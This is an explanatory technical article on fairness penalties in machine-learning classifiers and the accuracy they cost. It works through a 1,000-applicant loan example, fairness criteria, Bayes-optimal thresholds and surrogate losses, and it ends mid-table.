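# Fairness penalties in model training and what they cost in accuracy

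## Group disparities, and where training can act on them

A fairness penalty is a term that developers add to the quantity a machine-learning model minimises in training, to favour models whose decisions differ less between groups, such as women and men. The idea comes from algorithmic fairness, a field whose researchers held their first workshop on machine learning in 2014. They study the models that banks, courts, hospitals and employers use to decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial at home or who gets an interview. A model trained only to predict accurately often gives one group far more good outcomes than another. Developers can narrow the difference, but this usually makes the model less accurate. The size of the loss depends on which difference they measure and at what stage they intervene.

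### Training a classifier

Most research on fairness penalties deals with binary classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. A lender builds one from records of past borrowers. Each record holds features (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label, Y, equal to 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers. In logistic regression, the simplest common kind, every feature has a weight, and the formula adds up the weighted features and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

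s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training is a search for weights that give good scores on the past records, and the loss is the number that defines "good". The usual loss for one borrower is −log s if the borrower repaid and −log(1 − s) if not. For someone who repaid, a score of 0.8 therefore costs 0.22 and a score of 0.3 costs 1.20. The training objective is the average over all n records:

L(w, b) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss(s(xᵢ), yᵢ)

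Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast L would rise if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. The number of wrong decisions would not work as the loss, because it stays the same under most tiny changes to a weight and then jumps, so its gradient gives no direction. Group approval rates behave the same way, which is a problem for a developer who wants to put one into the loss.

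The bank picks a threshold and approves (Ŷ = 1) everyone whose score exceeds it. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the decision matches the outcome, P(Ŷ = Y). If the scores equal the true chances of repayment, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy any rule can reach from those features. But a bank may care more about one mistake than the other. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) weights a wrongful refusal by 1 − c and a wrongful approval by c, which makes c the best threshold. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as on a good customer turned away, c is 0.8. When c is 0.5, both mistakes count equally, and minimising the weighted error is the same as maximising accuracy.

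### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose a bank has trained such a model and 1,000 people apply, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. For simplicity, assume the scores are exactly right, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 100 | approve |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | approve |
| 0.45 | 0 | 100 | refuse |
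| 0.3 | 100 | 200 | refuse |

The bank approves 400 people in A, or 80%, and 200 people in B, or 40%. Of the 600 it approves, it can expect 440 to repay (300 in A and 140 in B). Of the 400 it refuses, 265 would have defaulted (70 in A and 195 in B). That makes 705 right decisions in 1,000, an expected accuracy of 70.5%. No other rule based on these scores has a higher expected accuracy, because the bank has already picked the likelier outcome for each applicant.

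This rule doesn't use group membership. Two people with the same score get the same answer, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from differences in how the two groups' scores are distributed. Developers measure any intervention against a baseline model like this one, trained for prediction with no fairness term.

### Three fairness criteria

The sensitive attribute (G in the formulas here) is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that divides people into the groups being compared. A disparity is the measured difference in some rate between those groups. Researchers disagree about which rate to compare.

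Under demographic parity, every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank misses this by 40 points. Equal opportunity concerns only the people who merit the favourable decision, here those who would repay, and equalises their approval rate, known as the true-positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Group A contains 330 people who would repay, and the bank approves 300 of them, or 90.9%. In group B it approves 140 out of 245, or 57.1%. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, whose approval rate is the false-positive rate:

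P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Here too the bank falls short. It lends to 100 of A's 170 future defaulters (58.8%) and to 60 of B's 255 (23.5%).

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. A bank that knew who would repay would approve 66% of A and 49% of B, which misses demographic parity by 17 points but meets both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

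The strength of the perfect-predictor argument depends on the label, as a well-known case from criminal justice shows. COMPAS is a commercial score that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Among those with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. But Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that arrests reflect where and how police work as well as crime, so a model with equal true-positive rates on arrest data may still be unequal with respect to actual offending.

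In the same data, the size of the disparity depends heavily on which rate is compared. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the two groups look similar on that measure. The loan example is similar, with scores that are exactly right within each group but decisions that miss equalized odds by more than 30 points on both rates. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score that is correct within each group will not usually satisfy equalized odds.

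Even with the criterion settled, there are several ways to measure one model's disparity, and they give different numbers. The bank's approval rates differ by 40 points, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 in the "80% rule" of the legal literature. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) measures disparity both in yes-or-no decisions and in the scores themselves, since in some settings a human official reads the score and decides. The bank's average score is 0.66 in group A and 0.49 in group B, so the gap in scores is only 17 points. Yang and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, which makes sense when there are more than two groups. The bank approves 60% of everyone, so its disparity on their measure is 20 points. Anyone comparing published results has to check which measure each paper uses.

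A developer can check for disparities by sex and race separately or check every combination, such as Black women. Parity across all the combinations also limits the separate disparities, but the reverse is not always true. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, and measured rates are noisier for smaller groups.

### Data, training or finished model

Developers can act at three points, which the literature calls pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

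Pre-processing changes the training data but not the training procedure. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the common forms: giving some records more weight, resampling so that groups are comparably represented, and transforming the features to hide the sensitive attribute while keeping what helps prediction. The lender might, for example, give more weight to past borrowers from group B who repaid their loans. The weakness of pre-processing is that a model trained on balanced data can still produce unbalanced approvals.

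In-processing changes the training itself. The developer adds a fairness penalty to the loss, limits the disparity between groups, or splits prediction and fairness into two linked optimisation problems. Because the disparity is part of the calculation that sets the weights, the developer can directly trade predictive accuracy for a smaller disparity.

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its scores are used. The bank could lower the threshold for group B from 0.5 to 0.4. The 100 applicants who scored 0.45 would then be approved, raising B's approval rate from 40% to 60%.

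Circumstances often settle the choice. Defrance and colleagues note that a company that buys a model trained on private data cannot pre-process that data, and an organisation that publishes a dataset cannot promise that models others train on it will treat groups alike. Separate thresholds require knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made, which is often infeasible. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing also risks discarding relevant information, and post-processing may leave the causes of a disparity untouched and create new feedback loops.

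Pre-processing is the most common approach in practice. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% used it, most often resampling, while 17.2% used post-processing. The credit-approval projects in that sample had tried pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

### With and without the attribute at prediction time

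In-processing needs the sensitive attribute during training, because computing a group's approval rate requires knowing who is in the group. Whether the finished model also takes the attribute as an input is a separate decision. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "attribute-aware" for a model that has the attribute both in training and at prediction, and "attribute-blind" for one that has it only in training.

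Withholding group membership from a model at prediction time does not by itself make the groups' outcomes more alike. Hardt and his co-authors rejected the idea that it would, because other features, which they called redundant encodings, often allow a good guess at the missing attribute. In the loan example, a score of 0.45 is a redundant encoding because only members of B have it. The bank could therefore lower its threshold to 0.4 for everyone, without asking anyone's group, and still raise approvals only in B.

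The trick fails at a score of 0.3, because 100 people from A and 200 from B share that score. An attribute-aware rule can approve some of the B applicants and none of the A applicants. An attribute-blind rule has to treat all 300 alike unless some other feature distinguishes them. Song and colleagues' general formulas for the best possible rules follow the same pattern. For demographic parity, the attribute-aware rule shifts the threshold by a fixed amount for each group, while the attribute-blind rule shifts it for each person according to the probability that someone with their features belongs to a given group.

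Both kinds of model depend on reasonably complete and accurate group labels in the training data. *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a recent in-processing method, measures this dependence on a task built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Ordinary training left a demographic-parity gap of 52.8 points. With the new method, the gap was 21.8 points when 10% of the group labels were missing and 28.0 when 30% were missing. Wrong labels did more harm. The gap was 28.3 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and at 30% the method's benefit disappeared. This makes sense because a wrong label distorts the fairness calculation, while a person with no label is left out of it.

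### The datasets that recur

Researchers test most of these methods on a handful of public datasets. In 558 fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of the Adult dataset and 81 of the COMPAS records. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) criticize the field's continued reliance on so few datasets and offer a corpus of 44 alternatives.

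The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) showed that this cut-off was at the 76th percentile of income overall but the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women, so always predicting "no" is right for nearly nine in ten people in either group. When they lowered the cut-off to around $25,000, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more than it did at $50,000.

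The COMPAS file that most researchers use contains 7,214 Broward County defendants who received scores in 2013 and 2014, and labels each by whether they were arrested again within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept defendants with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, while dropping those who had not. This inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

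To replace the Adult dataset, Ding and colleagues built five tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger source of census data. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, has kept the same address, is employed, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The income task, ACSIncome, has 1,664,500 records in its 2018 version and is the most influential among researchers, according to *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). A standard decision-tree model is right 79.7% of the time on ACSIncome, compared with 63.1% for always giving the more common answer. On the address task the figures are 75.7% and 73.6%, so a fairness method can lower the model's accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points before the model does no better than always giving the more common answer.

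## Why closing a gap between groups can cost accuracy, and how little it can cost

The bank's baseline rule already picks the likelier outcome for every applicant, so changing any of its decisions can only add expected errors. How many it adds depends on how close the applicant is to the threshold. Write η for a person's true chance of repaying. Approving that person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η. Switching from the better decision to the worse one therefore adds

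|η − (1 − η)| = |2η − 1|

expected errors. That is 0.1 of an error for an applicant at 0.45, 0.2 at 0.6, 0.4 at 0.3 and 0.6 at 0.8. Near 0.5 the prediction is close to a coin toss, and overruling it costs almost nothing.

### Closing the 40-point gap

The bank can narrow the gap by approving more people in B or refusing more in A. It should start with the decisions that add the fewest expected errors when reversed, which are the refusals of B's 100 applicants with a 0.45 probability of repaying. Approving them raises B's approval rate to 60% and adds 100 × 0.1 = 10 expected errors, which lowers accuracy by 1 point.

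The change that adds the next fewest errors is refusing A's 100 applicants at 0.6. It closes the remaining 20 points of the gap and adds 20 errors, which lowers accuracy by 2 points.

| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Accuracy | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 40% | 70.5% | 90.9% | 57.1% |
| Also approve B at 0.45 | 80% | 60% | 69.5% | 90.9% | 75.5% |
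| Also refuse A at 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 67.5% | 72.7% | 75.5% |

So demographic parity lowers this bank's accuracy by at least 3 points, though closing the first half of the gap lowers it by only 1. The method that loses the least accuracy also rejects 100 people whom the baseline would have approved, 60 of whom would have repaid. To avoid this, the bank could instead approve half of B's 200 applicants at 0.3. Both groups would then have an 80% approval rate, but accuracy would fall by 5 points in total.

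The last two columns show that the equal-opportunity gap also shrinks, from 33.8 points to 2.8, although the bank did not target it. The gap reverses direction, leaving B slightly ahead.

### The most accurate rule under a limit

The same reasoning works for any population. Suppose a rule refuses someone in B who scores 0.6 and approves someone in B who scores 0.45. Swapping the two decisions keeps B's approval rate the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.3. A rule that allows such a swap can't be the most accurate one at its level of disparity, so the most accurate rule must approve everyone in a group above some cut-off score and nobody below it. The cut-off can differ between the two groups. Researchers call this rule the Bayes-optimal fair classifier. "Bayes-optimal" means that no rule can do better on average given the true probabilities.

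To find the cut-offs, let λ be the accuracy the bank would give up to close one unit of the gap. (The same λ will later multiply the fairness penalty in training.) In a group that makes up a share π of n applicants, one reversal moves the approval rate by 1/(πn) and costs |2η − 1|/n in accuracy. It is worth making when |2η − 1| is below λ/π. With A as the group that the baseline favours, this gives the thresholds for demographic parity:

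- group A: 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)
- group B: 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

For equal opportunity, only people who would repay count towards the rate, so reversing a decision moves it in proportion to η. Let r_A be the share of all applicants who are in A and would repay (0.33 here), and r_B the same for B (0.245). The thresholds become:

- group A: 1/(2 − λ/r_A)
- group B: 1/(2 + λ/r_B)

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) give both pairs in an equivalent form in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. At λ = 0.15, the demographic-parity thresholds are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, which reproduces the last row of the table. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 gives the same decisions.

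For equal opportunity, the right λ is 0.11, which puts A's threshold at exactly 0.6, where 100 applicants are tied. Refusing all of them would overshoot and refusing none would leave a gap, so the bank has to refuse about 85, chosen by lottery. This brings the true-positive rate to 75.5% in both groups and accuracy to 67.8%. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that the best rule may need this kind of randomisation at the thresholds. Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that scores vary continuously, so that ties hardly ever happen. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, drop that assumption, and their optimal rule may randomise among tied options.

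The trade-off curve shows the best accuracy possible at every level of disparity. For the bank and demographic parity, it runs from 70.5% accuracy at a 40-point gap, through 69.5% at 20 points, to 67.5% at zero. Lotteries achieve the points on the straight lines between these. The curve gets steeper as the gap closes because the developer first reverses the decisions that lose the least accuracy. Menon and Williamson (2018) proved in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* that closing each further point of the gap always loses at least as much accuracy as closing the one before. Their proof applies to differences between rates and doesn't extend to ratios such as the one in the 80% rule.

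The curve depends on the population and the information available about it, so it limits pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods equally (Wilms and Heitz, 2026, *Fairness vs Performance*). No penalty or training scheme can get above it, and methods that do well should end up making similar decisions. Wilms and Heitz also extend the result to measures of how much a decision benefits or harms the people concerned. Under some of these measures, though not under demographic parity, the best rule can be to approve the people in a group with the *lowest* scores, which other researchers have criticised as cherry-picking.

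### When the group is unknown at prediction time

An attribute-blind rule has to work from p_A(x) and p_B(x), the probabilities that someone with features x belongs to A or to B. On the scale used above, Menon and Williamson's optimal rule for demographic parity approves a person when η(x) exceeds

1/2 + (λ/2) · (p_A(x)/π_A − p_B(x)/π_B)

The threshold rises for people who look like members of A and falls for people who look like members of B. For equal opportunity, the rule uses the probability of belonging to each group among people who would repay, and it multiplies η by the correction instead of adding it to the threshold.

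In the loan example, parity lowers accuracy much more when the bank doesn't know the groups. Suppose no other feature distinguishes applicants with the same score. Closing the first 20 points of the gap still lowers accuracy by 1 point, since everyone at 0.45 is in B. But the 0.6 band contains 100 people from each group, so refusing all of them leaves the gap unchanged. The bank could instead approve everyone in the 0.3 band, which has 100 people from A and 200 from B. That would close the remaining 20 points and add 300 × 0.4 = 120 errors. Refusing half of the 0.8 band would also close the gap and add 120 errors. Either way, parity lowers accuracy by 13 points in total, to 57.5%, compared with 3 points when the bank knows the groups. The bank would be just as accurate if it approved all 1,000 applicants.

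This is an extreme case. Real applicants have many features, and the better those features reveal the group, the closer an attribute-blind rule can come to setting a separate threshold for each group. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which an in-processing method produced group-specific thresholds without the attribute as an input. Whether that counts as leaving the attribute out is a legal and moral question.

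Guessing each person's group and applying that group's threshold can leave a gap and lose more accuracy than necessary. In the loan example, suppose the thresholds are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The bank guesses A for everyone at 0.8, B for everyone at 0.45 or 0.3, and picks a group at random for each person at 0.6. It approves 70% of A and 50% of B. The gap is still 20 points and accuracy has dropped by 3 points, although the same gap can be reached with a drop of 1 point. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that for models that predict a number, correcting by a guessed attribute also generally fails to achieve parity. The optimal rule avoids this problem by using the probability that a person belongs to each group, so an uncertain guess produces only a small shift.

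Menon and Williamson turned their formula into a simple procedure. It trains one model to predict the label and another to predict the attribute, for instance by logistic regression, and combines the two scores. Changing λ requires no retraining. They tested the procedure on a German credit dataset, using whether a person was over 25 as the attribute. The procedure was generally competitive with a method that builds a fairness limit into training, and it made fewer errors at the stricter fairness levels.

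### When closing the gap is free

Sometimes the baseline's gap is already within the limit, so meeting the limit does not reduce accuracy. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states that if the most accurate unconstrained rule has a disparity no larger than the limit, it is also the most accurate fair rule. For example, a bank allowed a 40-point gap would not need to change a model whose gap is already smaller.

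According to Menon and Williamson, how much the gap can narrow without reducing accuracy depends on how closely the chance of a good label is aligned with the chance of belonging to one group. If the people likely to repay are also mostly the people likely to be in A, the most accurate rule favours A, and any narrowing reduces accuracy. If the two are poorly aligned, the most accurate rule is already nearly fair. The constraint also has less effect when the groups' features overlap so much that they can't be used to predict group membership.

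Menon and Williamson illustrate this with one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone with x above 0 has a good label, and everyone with x above some number t is in the sensitive group. At t = 0 the label and the group coincide, so the conflict between fairness and accuracy is greatest. As t rises, they coincide less, and more fairness is possible without losing accuracy. Beyond that point, error grows linearly with fairness, because the labels are certain and each reversed decision adds a full error. When Menon and Williamson replace the certain labels with probabilities that rise smoothly in x, the line becomes a curve, because decisions about people near the threshold can change with little added error. Their general formula for the added error sums |η − c| over everyone whose decision changes, where c is the threshold that suits the bank's costs. At c = 0.5 this is half of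 the |2η − 1| used above, because their error measure gives each mistake a weight of one half.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can reduce accuracy by very different amounts in the same population. In the loan example, the reductions are similar, 3.0 and 2.7 points, even though the base rates (the shares who would repay) differ by 17 points, because the scores are fairly uninformative. With a perfect predictor, equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy at all, but demographic parity would require reversing 85 correct decisions, which would lower accuracy by 8.5 points. So when base rates differ, better prediction can increase the accuracy lost to demographic parity while eliminating the loss from equal opportunity.

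Equal opportunity can, however, reduce accuracy more than demographic parity does. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50%. In A, half the people score 0.9 and half 0.1, while in B, half score 0.6 and half 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds with no loss of accuracy. But the true-positive rate is 90% in A and 60% in B, because the features predict repayment much less well in B, and closing that gap lowers accuracy. A developer who finds this pattern may do better to look for more informative features for B than to move the thresholds.

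### Estimating the curve from probabilities alone

The loan example needed only each applicant's probability and group. Sharma and colleagues use the same information to estimate the trade-off curve for a real dataset without training a fair model or looking at the features. They call the probabilities soft labels, in contrast to the yes-or-no outcomes normally recorded. Their method extends an older one that estimates the lowest error any classifier can reach by averaging the smaller of η and 1 − η over everyone. For the bank, that average is 0.295, which matches the baseline's 70.5% accuracy.

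The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the records at random into two parts.
2. From one part, estimate the size of each group and, for equal opportunity, the share of people who are in each group and have a good label. For any λ, these numbers give the thresholds.
3. On the other part, apply the thresholds and estimate the error rate and the disparity from the probabilities.
4. Start at λ = 0. If the disparity is already within the tolerance, there is no trade-off and the search stops.
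5. Otherwise, search by bisection, trying the middle of the possible range of λ and then the middle of whichever half contains the answer. Each λ tried adds a point to the curve.

λ has a small range, which for demographic parity ends at the larger group's share of the population, or 0.5 in the loan example. The first try is half of that, 0.25, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25. With these, the model approves 60% of A and all of B, so λ is too large. The second try is 0.125, which gives thresholds of 0.625 and 0.375, and the model approves 60% of both groups.

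Bisection works because raising λ never increases the signed gap between A and B. The proofs also assume that, within each group, the probabilities vary continuously and some people score at least 0.5. The loan example breaks the continuity assumption because it has blocks of identical scores, and parity was reachable there without a lottery only by luck. For the error and disparity estimates, Sharma and colleagues also assume that no narrow band of scores contains too many people, because otherwise a slight mistake in a threshold could change many decisions.

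Sharma and colleagues work out how many records are enough, and the number is much larger when a group is small. Suppose a developer wants a demographic-parity threshold accurate to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, and the group needs a shift of 0.15. By their formula, about 7,900 records suffice if the group is half the population, and about 197,000 if it is a tenth. These are worst-case guarantees and fewer records may do in practice, but a curve for a small minority deserves more suspicion than one for two equal groups. The guarantees cover each λ separately, and extending them to the whole bisection search, which picks each λ from the data, takes a further argument that they only sketch.

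They tested the method on three kinds of data. The first was synthetic, with 100 features drawn from normal distributions, so they could calculate the true probabilities. The second was CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by many people, where the share of annotators who chose a class served as its probability. No standard fairness dataset has labels like these, so they made a fairness task from the photographs, using one way of dividing them (such as animals versus artifacts) as the label and another as the group. The third was the Adult dataset, with probabilities estimated by logistic regression.

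On all of these, Sharma and colleagues' estimated curve had lower error at a given disparity than three methods for producing fair classifiers: Exp-Grad, which retrains under a fairness constraint; OxonFair, which tunes the thresholds of a finished model; and Fairret, which adds a penalty to the loss. They plot the shortfalls but don't summarise them as a number. Many of the methods also stayed above the lowest possible error even with no fairness requirement. Part of their distance from the curve is therefore ordinary prediction error, perhaps from overfitting, rather than accuracy lost to fairness.

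A fourth method, MIFPO, gave a lower curve for demographic parity in almost every case. Sharma and colleagues reply that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which may not match the true curve. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true curve for the Adult dataset, so we can't tell from that comparison which estimate is closer.

### What noisy probabilities do to the estimate

The guarantees hold only for exact probabilities, and Sharma and colleagues leave noisy probabilities to future work. In practice, a developer nearly always has noisy ones, and their errors can make the estimate too high or too low.

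Scores that are too coarse make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it has to. Suppose the bank's model can't distinguish A's applicants at 0.8 from those at 0.6 and gives all 400 their average, 0.75. The bank can no longer pick out the applicants at 0.6, whose refusal would add fewer errors, and refusing any of the 400 now appears to add 0.5 of an error. The best remaining option is to approve half of B's applicants at 0.3, which raises the estimated loss of accuracy from parity from 3 points to 5. That estimate is right for a bank that has only this model, but too high as an estimate of what the applicants' features would allow. Overconfident scores, which are too close to 0 or 1, also inflate the estimate because they make every reversed decision appear to add more errors than it does.

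Random noise tends to make the achievable error look too low. If someone's true probability is 0.5 but their noisy score is 0.4 or 0.6, any decision about them is wrong half the time. The estimate counts only 0.4 of an error, because it uses the same score to choose the decision and to calculate its error. CIFAR-10H has this problem too, since with 50 annotators, the recorded split for a picture that divides opinion evenly will be off by about 6 percentage points on average. So when an estimated curve lies below every trained method, some of the distance may be noise. If the recorded labels are biased, the probabilities learned from them will also be biased, however precise they look.

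Wilms and Heitz describe a way to grade decisions separately from making them. The developer trains an ordinary predictor, tries many pairs of group thresholds on separate records with known outcomes, and counts the actual mistakes. The resulting curve shows what that predictor can achieve, though a better predictor might do better. A developer who also calculates the curve from the predicted probabilities can see how much the answer depends on trusting them.

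## Writing the gap as a term in the loss

A developer who trains with a fairness penalty minimises the sum of two terms:

J = L + λ · R

Training minimises L + λ·R, where L is the average prediction loss, R is the fairness penalty, and λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0, training produces the baseline model. A larger λ trades a higher prediction loss for a smaller penalty. Authors scale the two terms differently, so their values of λ aren't comparable. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) minimises (1 − λ)·L + λ·R, where a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 1 in L + λ·R.

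Some fairness penalties would not reduce the bank's 40-point gap. A calibration penalty, for example, grows when a group's scores are wrong on average, but the bank's scores are exactly right, so the penalty is already zero. Finocchiaro proves more generally that a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged in every population only if minimising it alone would lead to the same decisions as minimising the prediction loss, or if the penalty is the same whatever the decisions. Calibration penalties and limits on each group's average loss meet that condition, though they can still help when a model is too simple to fit every group well. Penalties on differences in approval rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates do not meet it, so they can change who gets a loan.

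The approval rate can't serve as R because, like the number of wrong decisions, it has no useful gradient. In logistic regression, w·x + b is the log-odds, written t here, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to t = 0. The 100 applicants in B who score 0.45 have t = −0.20. If training raises everyone's t in B by 0.1, B's approval rate stays at 40%, but if it raises t by slightly more than 0.2, the rate jumps to 60%. Developers therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a surrogate, a smooth function of the score. Most of the differences between penalties come from the choice of surrogate.

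### The squared difference of mean scores

The simplest surrogate for the decision is the score. If m_A and m_B are the two groups' mean scores and D = m_A − m_B, the penalty is R = D². Raising one person's score slightly changes R at a rate of

- 2D/n_A for a person in A
- −2D/n_B for a person in B

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. A score changes with its log-odds at a rate of s(1 − s), so the gradient for the model's weights is

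∂R/∂w = 2D · [ (1/n_A) Σ_A sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)xᵢ − (1/n_B) Σ_B sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)xᵢ ]

While A has the higher mean, a training step pushes scores down in A and up in B. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.16 at 0.8, so the push on the log-odds is strongest near the threshold. Each member of a smaller group gets a stronger push because the same change in the group's mean has to come from fewer people. For equal opportunity, the developer averages scores only over people who repaid. Equalized odds requires a second term for people who defaulted.

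The loan example shows where this push and the prediction loss balance. Suppose the model is flexible enough to give every combination of group and true probability η its own score. Training then settles at

- s = η − (2λD/π_A) · s(1 − s) in A
- s = η + (2λD/π_B) · s(1 − s) in B

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of applicants. Setting s to 0.5 gives the true probability at which the decision changes: 1/2 + λD/(2π_A) in A and 1/2 − λD/(2π_B) in B. These are the optimal thresholds for demographic parity, with λD in place of λ. The penalty therefore reverses decisions in the right order, starting with those that add the fewest errors.

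As training reduces D, the pressure to reduce it further weakens. A weight of about 0.57 is enough to approve B's applicants at 0.45, which halves the approval gap, and by then D has fallen from 0.17 to 0.09. Closing the rest of the gap means refusing A's applicants at 0.6, which takes a weight of about 51. If those applicants had a true probability of 0.61, no weight would be large enough. The mean scores would become equal before the 0.61 group crossed the threshold, leaving a penalty of zero and an approval gap of 20 points.

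### Equal averages, unequal approvals

The gap in mean scores can close while the gap in approval rates stays the same. The bank's mean scores are 0.66 for group A and 0.49 for the other group. Suppose training lowers the scores of A's 300 best applicants from 0.8 to about 0.517 and changes nothing else. A's mean falls to 0.49, so the penalty is zero. But 0.517 is still above the threshold, so every decision stays the same and the approval rates still differ by 40 percentage points.

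A flexible model wouldn't learn this change, because it raises the average prediction loss by 0.052, whereas equalising the means by spreading the adjustment over all the applicants raises it by only 0.017. A less flexible model may not be able to spread the adjustment that way. Logistic regression uses one set of weights to score everyone, and the easiest way to equalise the means may be to compress scores that are far from the threshold.

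*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the surrogate-fairness gap as the true disparity minus the surrogate's disparity. The gap is 40 − 17 = 23 points for the bank's baseline and 40 points after the change to 0.517. The penalty acts only on the surrogate's disparity, so nothing in the objective keeps the gap small.

They also propose a correction called balanced surrogates, which multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor that makes the two disparities equal for the current model. For the bank's baseline the factor is 0.53, since 0.66 − 0.53 × 0.49 = 0.40. The developer retrains with that factor, recalculates it, and repeats until the factor settles. In tests on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets, this made models fairer when the surrogate was a poor match for the decision, but sometimes made them slightly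 less fair when the match was already good.

### Covariance, and surrogates without an upper limit

Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed one of the best-known penalties in 2017. It uses the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. In logistic regression that distance is proportional to the log-odds, so the covariance can be written as

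Cov = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · tᵢ

where z is +1 for A and −1 for B, and z̄ is its average. The developer penalises the square or absolute value of this number, or sets a limit on it. As Yao and colleagues show, it is the difference between the groups' mean distances, multiplied by a constant. For the bank it is 0.38.

The penalty is attractive because it is convex in a linear model, since t is a linear function of the weights. Adding it to the logistic loss therefore creates no false minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. This applies to demographic parity. The equal-opportunity version isn't convex, and Zafar's group needed a more complicated procedure to solve it, according to Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*.

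The weakness of the covariance penalty is that log-odds have no upper limit. Suppose training raises the scores of B's 100 best applicants from 0.8 to 0.995. They were all already approved, so no decision changes, but their log-odds each rise by almost 4, enough to bring the covariance to zero. B's mean score rises by only 4 points, so the squared difference of mean scores would still reflect most of the gap.

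Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers with the linear surrogate and found that points unusually far from the decision boundary made up 7.6% of the Adult test data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of Bank Marketing. The model gave nearly all of them a positive prediction. Such points make the penalty a worse guide to the approval gap. They also make it less stable, because a few extreme points can change it a lot. On the same three datasets, a bounded surrogate gave smaller approval gaps than three unbounded ones, and its results varied less between runs. All of these tests used linear classifiers, so they provide little evidence about neural networks.

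### Steeper surrogates

Yao and colleagues recommend the bounded surrogate 1/(1 + exp(−wt)), which is the usual score with an adjustable steepness w. It equals the score at w = 1 and approaches the yes-or-no decision as w grows. The table shows the gap it measures for the bank and its slope for applicants at each score.

| w | Measured gap | Slope at 0.8 | Slope at 0.6 | Slope at 0.45 | Slope at 0.3 |
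|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 points | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 34.3 points | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 39.6 points | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

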